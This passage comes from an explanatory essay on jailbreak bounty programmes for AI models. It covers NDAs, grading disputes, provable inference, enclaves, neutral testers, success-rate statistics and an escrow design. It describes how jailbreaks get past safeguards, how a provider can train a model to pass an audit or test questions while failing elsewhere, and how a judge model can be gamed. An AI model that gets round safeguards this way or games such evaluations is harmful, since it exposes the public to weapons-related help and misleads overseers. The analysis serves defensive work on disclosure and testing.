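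Players had to be adults, and people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba couldn't enter. They could share their attacks 30 days after the contest ended, much sooner than the developers' NDAs allow. Gray Swan and its partners got an irrevocable licence to use and share every entry. *DEF CON 33*, the rules of a later contest, allowed Gray Swan to change the rules or prizes before it opened.

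### What the developers gain

The most immediate benefit of a jailbreak report is that the developer can fix the problem. After the Amazon researchers' report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Because a fix can have side effects like this, a developer may reasonably decide that a minor jailbreak isn't worth fixing.

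Old jailbreaks are also useful for testing new models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, used 28 of them. Some came from the company's bounty, and others from British and US government testers or published research. Earlier studies had found that complicated jailbreaks make a model worse at its task, so an attacker who got past the safeguards might still receive poor answers.

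Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce performance less in more capable models. On five sets of science questions, jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. They therefore recommend that developers not rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. The bounty helped make the test realistic because most of the attacks came from experienced people working against safeguards in actual use, whereas earlier work had relied mostly on attacks from academic papers.

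### The complaint about secrecy and grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both know these channels from experience. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. They object that a researcher who wants to report a weapons-related jailbreak has to be accepted into a private programme, sign an NDA and submit to a hidden grading rubric. A developer that advertises how well its models resist attack also has a reason to grade a successful attack as less serious. FAR.AI has good contacts at the companies, but the companies still dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act on its findings.

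A dispute in June 2026 shows how much depends on the developer's judgement. A researcher said they had jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was assessing a claim against its own product.

The developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy. If someone posts a working jailbreak on social media, others can use it to collect weapons information until the developer blocks it, a danger that Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. Developers are also justified in keeping the model's answers secret indefinitely, because instructions for a weapon work just as well after the jailbreak is blocked, whereas an exploit for a smart contract becomes mostly harmless once the project fixes the flaw. A detailed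 public rubric could cause a similar problem if it revealed what a correct answer contains.

These reasons don't justify everything in the NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep prompts and harmful answers secret but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. The current agreements don't make clear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn more than one of them.

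Anthropic says it limits its programme to invited researchers so it can give them timely feedback. Vetting also keeps out people who would use a bounty as cover for seeking weapons information. But Anthropic does not require an NDA for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's intervention. The type of information may also matter, since companies can fix a software flaw once they know about it, but nobody can fix a disease that way.

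They also suspect that developers ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record that a developer knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. That would explain SpaceXAI's silence, but so would a shortage of staff to read the reports.

### What a fair exchange could fix

Fair exchange could protect a researcher from a buyer who reads a jailbreak and then refuses to pay. Every paid route here requires the researcher to deliver first, as in most blockchain bounties. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer refusing to pay for a jailbreak that passed its test. NDAs could hide such cases, but non-payment doesn't seem to be researchers' main grievance.

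A developer would also have to agree to trade this way. Anthropic's public security bounty forbids researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosure, and its promise not to sue them applies only if they disclose unconditionally. These rules cover ordinary security flaws, but if a developer applied them to jailbreaks, a researcher who sent a proof and withheld the method until paid would violate them unless the developer had invited such offers.

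A protocol could also make shifting criteria less of a problem. If the developer committed to its questions and grading rules before testing began, it couldn't quietly change them after seeing a submission. This would have limited value if the rules left a lot to judgement.

It is easier to prove who had a jailbreak first. OpenAI's April terms offered payment only for the first universal jailbreak, and 0DIN uses its own database clock to decide who shares a reward. For a jailbreak that 0DIN rates medium or higher, a second report gets a share only if it arrives within seven days. A researcher who published a commitment on a blockchain would have independent evidence of when they had the jailbreak, but the programme would still have to agree to recognise that date.

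A payment protocol can't make a developer buy a jailbreak. Researchers have no offer to accept if OpenAI rejects them, or if the model's developer excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program. Nor can a protocol release a researcher from an NDA or make a developer read and answer reports.

It can't make a developer fix the problem either. A blockchain project that ignores a serious flaw may lose all its customers' money within hours, so it has a strong reason to act once it has the exploit. An AI developer may never find out that someone used a jailbreak to get help with a weapon, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

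To address these problems, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, with rewards funded by the developers. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a shared public standard, notify every affected developer and relevant government body at once, and let researchers publish after a limited delay. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. Researchers and developers would both have to trust the clearinghouse with working jailbreaks, but it could publish how long each company took to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though developers don't have to respond to them.

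## Could a jailbreak be sold like a smart-contract exploit?

Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that gets a model to answer most questions about making biological weapons, and the developer offers $50,000 for one, as OpenAI does. She fears the developer will read her method and then call it minor. The seller of a smart-contract exploit has the same fear but can protect herself with a zero-knowledge proof and a hash lock. Most of that scheme fails for jailbreaks because they differ from smart-contract exploits in several ways.

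| | Contract exploit | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Public code that anyone can copy and run | Weights and filters on the developer's servers |
| Same input, run twice | Same result | Often a different answer |
| Harm | A balance falls by a measurable amount | Someone judges how much the answer would help an attacker |
| Value to the finder without a buyer | Up to the whole balance | Usually nothing |

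Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and most leading developers keep theirs secret. The model uses them to write an answer one token at a time. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not a digital coin.) It usually picks each token at random, favouring likely ones, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Even with the same seed, the answer may change. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on how the server groups its work, and that one changed token can alter every later one.

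The last row of the table affects the price because Hydra's pricing rule starts from the contract's balance. A jailbreak has no such balance, so the $50,000 is just the amount one company chose to offer.

### Does the buyer already have it?

The model runs only on the developer's servers, so the researcher can't test her jailbreak without sending it to the developer. Arguably, she then has no secret left to sell by the time the sale begins.

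This is only partly right, because the developer may already have her message without knowing it. Large developers receive far too many messages for people to read, and a successful jailbreak is one that the filters missed. But she can't sell the jailbreak without telling someone she has it. If she makes an offer under her own name, the developer can read her account's messages in an afternoon. If she used another account, the developer now knows there is something to find and can search its logs for dangerous answers. A few examples might be enough to fix the flaw.

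Even a commitment could expose her if she left out the random string, because the developer could hash every stored message and look for a match.

The argument fails completely for open-weight models, which anyone can download. She can test a jailbreak on her own computer, where nobody else sees the attempt. But the developer can't repair copies that other people already have, so it has less reason to pay. She could also develop the jailbreak on an open model and hope it works on the secret one, but she would need to send it to the secret model at least once to find out.

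Another possible exception is private inference, in which a server runs a model on a prompt it can't read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) shows that such methods can also provide some evidence of which computation the server ran. But these methods are much slower than ordinary inference, and a developer that screens messages for weapons content has little reason to offer a service that hides those messages.

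For most jailbreaks, then, secrecy can't protect the seller for long once she announces what she has. She needs the reward to be out of the developer's control before the announcement, and she needs someone other than the developer to judge the result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answer

Running a model to get an answer is called inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Until recently, producing such proofs was far too slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint by Xie and colleagues that reports 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core, or about 42 hours for a 1,000-token answer.

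Newer systems are much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers from small models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists results for several other systems, including one from the company Attestable. In November 2026 Solberg published Sable, and Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with outside cryptographers.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Reported speed | 1,000 tokens at that rate |
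|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | 42 hours |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 86 tokens per minute | 12 minutes |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 19 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | 23 seconds |
| FlashProve, one request | 400 billion | 17 tokens per second | 57 seconds |
| FlashProve, 24 requests together | 400 billion | 111 tokens per second | 9 seconds |

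These systems ran on different hardware, so the table doesn't measure progress precisely, but it does show that speed is no longer the main obstacle to proving a few answers. With FlashProve, proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), which is short for a detailed technical answer.

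A bigger obstacle is that only someone with the model's weights can make the proof. The seller of a contract exploit can prove her own claim, but a researcher selling a jailbreak would need the developer, who is also the buyer, to prove that its model gave a dangerous answer. The developer needs her prompt to do that, so the proof can't keep the jailbreak secret from the buyer. It could only stop the developer from testing the jailbreak on a safer model or misreporting the answer.

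FlashProve leaves some room for misreporting. Solberg writes that by default it checks only one token, the most likely next one. An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. It also accepts truncated replies, so a developer could end the answer just before the dangerous part. Sable checks the whole answer, including the random choices and where the answer ends. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, so it suits only open-weight models. It also makes the prompt public, so a researcher couldn't use it to sell a secret jailbreak of an open model.

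Both systems prove that an answer came from a copy of the model that uses integers, but developers usually serve a floating-point version. Sable's copy and the original agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time, so a jailbreak that works on the product could fail on the copy, or vice versa.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the floating-point computation itself. A prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. At the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of an answer's tokens without failing the check. Those settings are meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, but in a jailbreak test they would let a developer remove the few sentences that matter.

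With any of these systems, the researcher still has to trust the proof software and whoever judges the answer. She also has to trust that customers get the committed model, with the same filters around it. Song's first version doesn't cover separate filtering models, which a jailbreak often has to get past.

### An enclave that holds both secrets

The developer could instead load its model and filters into an enclave, and the researcher could send the enclave her encrypted jailbreak. The enclave would run the test, sign the result, and release the jailbreak only after payment. The test could run at close to normal speed and use the developer's usual arithmetic.

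This enclave has to hide a secret from whoever runs it, unlike one that tests a contract exploit. The developer could break in to get the jailbreak for free, or the researcher to get the weights, which are worth far more than $50,000. People have broken enclaves cheaply, so both sides would probably want the machine in a neutral data centre.

They would then be trusting the data centre's staff and the chip's manufacturer. According to noze, NVIDIA says that its protection for the H100, a widely used AI processor, doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Song says this approach works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. A developer that serves its model on those chips would have to test a different installation from the one its customers use.

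### Signed and notarised transcripts

The developer's server could instead sign every conversation, which would take much less computation. The researcher could then show an arbitrator exactly what she sent and what came back. Song objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect, and noze makes a similar point about logs, which can't show which weights produced an answer.

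This objection is weaker for jailbreaks. A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model gains by signing a false receipt, but a developer has no obvious reason to sign a dangerous answer that its model never gave. A dispute like the one over Fable 5 in June is more likely. Anthropic said then that some of the outputs a researcher had presented came from elsewhere. A signature covering the model's name, the time and the full conversation would have settled that part of the dispute.

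If the developer refuses to sign, a notary could vouch for what the server sent. Cryptographers have designed ways for a notary to do this by taking part in the encrypted web connection, without the server's cooperation. The developer and any arbitrator would then have to trust the notary not to help the researcher fake a conversation.

Neither kind of transcript hides the jailbreak from the developer, since the conversation passes through its servers. A transcript can't show how many attempts failed before one succeeded unless the server also numbers each request and the researcher can't switch accounts.

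### A neutral tester

The researcher could also give the jailbreak to an independent organisation that runs it and reports the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would do this and have outside specialists check answers that appear to pass. If a developer insisted on grading submissions itself, they would want an independent expert to hear appeals. The developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would show how often the expert was overruled.

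*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends similar safeguards for testing how well models resist jailbreaks. Testers would keep the prompts, outputs and scores in secure storage for authorised auditors to examine, and wouldn't rely on the developer's claims alone.

Both sides would have to trust the tester's competence, its honesty, and its ability to keep weapons information safe. The tester would also need to know that it was testing the same model customers get, which, as Pogorelec points out, an outside evaluator currently can't confirm. A simple partial solution is for the tester to buy access through ordinary accounts, since the developer couldn't easily treat its requests differently without knowing which ones they were.

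### How many successes are enough?

A single dangerous answer is weak evidence that a jailbreak is reliable. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If the researcher shows only the success, her jailbreak looks as good as one that always works.

Suppose the developer demands 8 successes in 10 tries and the researcher can't choose the seeds. If the jailbreak works with probability *p* each time, it passes with probability

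45*p*^8(1 − *p*)^2 + 10*p*^9(1 − *p*) + *p*^10.

A jailbreak that works 30% of the time has about a 0.16% chance of passing, and one that works 90% of the time has a 93% chance. A researcher who entered the weaker one 100 times would have about a 15% chance of at least one pass, so the rules need a limit on entries or a deposit for each one.

If the developer chooses the seeds instead, it can reject a jailbreak that works. Once it has seen a jailbreak that succeeds 90% of the time, it needs only about 30 private runs to find three seeds that fail, which is enough to reject the claim. The developer should therefore commit to a random number before seeing the jailbreak, and the researcher should commit to the jailbreak before seeing the number. The test can then compute its seeds from both. Sable similarly computes the seed from a number the customer supplies, the prompt and the commitment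 to the weights. Solberg warns that a server could still refuse to answer until it gets a favorable seed, so the rules should count refusals.

Deriving the seeds from the jailbreak itself, as Google derived its tests from its hidden circuit, would be simpler but unsafe here. A researcher who could run the test privately could take a jailbreak that works 30% of the time and keep changing a word to get ten new seeds until a version passed, which would take about 630 versions on average. Google's 9,024 tests prevented this. For a jailbreak, requiring 80 successes in 100 tests would be enough, since one that works 30% of the time would pass less than once in 10^23 attempts, while one that works 90% of the time would pass in about 99.9% of attempts.

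The researcher's jailbreak also has to work on many different questions. If it succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten questions and she gets one try per question, it works on all ten only 11% of the time. With three tries per question, that rises to 92%, so a programme that announces ten questions but not the number of tries leaves much of its standard undefined.

### Why an automatic judge can be fooled

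Each of these calculations assumes that someone can recognise a success. A simple program could check that the model didn't refuse, but many jailbroken answers are useless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) instructs graders to look for subtle factual errors and give no credit for general, harmless information. Anyone judging weapons-related answers needs enough expertise to do the same.

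An AI judge could apply such instructions automatically, and it is now possible to prove that it gave a certain score. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward models, which score other models' answers. A proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make, and an auditor could check it in about two to five seconds. A blockchain contract could check part of the proof for about 217,000 gas, but an auditor still had to check the rest. Liao and colleagues also found that a simpler proof remained valid when attached to a different request. In a bounty with that flaw, a seller could reuse the score from an old successful claim.

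Such a proof shows that the judge ran correctly, but Liao and colleagues don't claim that the judge is accurate. Trail of Bits exploited the same gap with its nonexistent quantum circuit. A project can write a precise condition for a contract exploit and fix the mistakes in it, whereas a judge model's condition is spread over billions of weights that nobody can read through.

If the judge is public and never changes, a seller can test answers on it privately until she finds one that scores well. She might learn that it gives high scores to confident technical language, then get the model to write nonsense in that style, which wouldn't require a jailbreak because the nonsense is harmless. If the judge is secret, she can't do this, but she also can't tell whether the developer's judge is fair.

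The developer can exploit a fixed test as well. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could design its training data so that its model passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy, yet got less than 30% right on new examples of the same kind. Similarly, a developer that knows the ten test questions could train its model to refuse those ten and little else.

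A tester can make both kinds of cheating harder by choosing new questions after the researcher has committed to her jailbreak. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for proofs that a model earned a certain score on a declared test. Such proofs could confirm that the score was calculated correctly, but experts would still have to decide whether the answers were dangerous.

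### Would Hydra's test work on models?

Hydra needs no judge because it runs several versions of a contract and pays when they disagree. A developer could try the same with several models or filters. If one lets a request through and the others block it, at least one is presumably wrong.

Models and filters often disagree about harmless requests. Suppose three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another. They would then disagree on about 3% of those messages, or about 30,000 a day for a service that receives a million. A bounty that paid for each disagreement would attract people who submit large numbers of borderline questions. Hydra's programmers could remove false alarms by making the specification more detailed, but nobody has an exact specification of a dangerous answer.

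Hydra also misses any mistake that every version shares, and jailbreaks often work on more than one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. This suggests that the exploit gap for models is small. Jailbreaks that work on every model are probably the most valuable, but a bounty based on disagreement between models would pay nothing for them.

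A developer could still treat disagreement among its filters as a warning, though this would not settle whether to pay the researcher. The developer could hold back the answer, which would annoy some honest users, or send a sample of such cases to human reviewers.

### A partial design

A workable scheme would probably use less cryptography than the blockchain designs and rely more on an independent tester. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose the public criteria, the tester, the limited embargo and a developer-funded reward. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests time-stamped submissions. The escrow, the rules for choosing questions and the way the parts fit together are extrapolated from the bounties and contingent payments already described. Nobody appears to have tested the whole arrangement.

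1. The developer publishes its criteria in enough detail for a biologist to apply them, along with the reward and the number of tries. The exact questions stay secret.
2. The developer puts $50,000 in escrow. The tester can release it, and the developer can't withdraw it while a claim is open.
3. The researcher publishes a commitment to her method, her name and a random string.
4. She sends the method to the tester. The tester picks questions at random from a large pool that it committed to in advance, so neither side could have prepared for them.
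5. The tester runs the jailbreak through ordinary customer accounts and records every attempt, including the failures.
6. Specialists grade the answers. If the jailbreak passes, the tester releases the money and sends the method to the developer, and to any other company whose model it affects.
7. After a repair or a fixed period, the researcher may describe her work in general terms. The prompts and dangerous answers stay secret.

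The test is simpler when run through ordinary accounts because neither side has to choose seeds. The server's randomness is good enough as long as the developer can't tell which requests belong to the test. The developer's security team may shut down some of the tester's accounts, and the tester has to treat these shutdowns as interruptions, not as failures of the jailbreak.

The developer might still notice the attempts and block the method during the test. The tester could watch for a jailbreak that stops working partway through, and the rules could count the earlier results. Since the money is already in escrow, the developer would save nothing by copying the method from its logs, unless it acted before the test began.

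The commitment helps settle who came first, but it can't identify duplicates. *ExTRUST* (2023), a system for comparing secret stockpiles of software flaws, matches hashes of flaw identifiers. The paper suggests a bounty could use this to pay the first finder without making anyone reveal a discovery in advance. But two people who find the same jailbreak will almost certainly word it differently, and changing one word changes the whole hash. The tester would have to read both methods and decide whether they are the same.

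In this design, the tester's specialists decide whether the jailbreak is valid. The researcher gives it to the tester before she is paid, but the tester has no reason to cheat her, and the escrow prevents the developer from refusing to pay once the tester approves the jailbreak. Everyone has to trust the tester. To make that easier, several developers could fund the tester jointly and pay it the same fee whatever it decides. The tester would still hold a collection of working jailbreaks and weapons information, which makes it an obvious target for thieves and spies.

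Proofs of inference could later reduce one part of this trust. If the developer gave ordinary customers proofs that identified the committed model, the tester could check that its own answers came from the same model. This would help most in a dispute about whether the developer had secretly changed the model during the test.

### The case against an open market

The only buyers in the design are companies that can fix the problem. An open market, where anyone could buy a tested jailbreak, would be much more dangerous.

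A weapons-related jailbreak is more like a phone exploit than a contract exploit, because its finder usually has no use for it and it becomes dangerous when it reaches someone who does. Reliable testing and payment would solve that buyer's main problem, telling a working jailbreak from a fake. Demand already exists, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks for designing explosives and planning attacks.

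As with a contract exploit, the seller can keep a copy of the jailbreak and sell it again. A fix stops it from working on one model, but it may still work on other developers' models. Each additional test produces more dangerous answers that someone has to store or destroy. A large market would pay many people to generate the material that the safeguards are supposed to withhold.

The best argument for opening the market to more buyers is that a black market may form anyway. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak illegally if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it. This is a reason to pay researchers well and accept more of them, but neither requires more buyers. The tester could check sellers' identities and accept payment only from developers whose models are affected.

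Restricting the buyers leaves researchers with little bargaining power. If only one company may buy a jailbreak of its model, it can offer as little as $500, or nothing. Joint funding and a shared price list would help, because the payment would depend on the severity of the jailbreak rather than on how much one developer cares about it. The price would also need to compete with what criminals pay, and nobody has published reliable figures on that.
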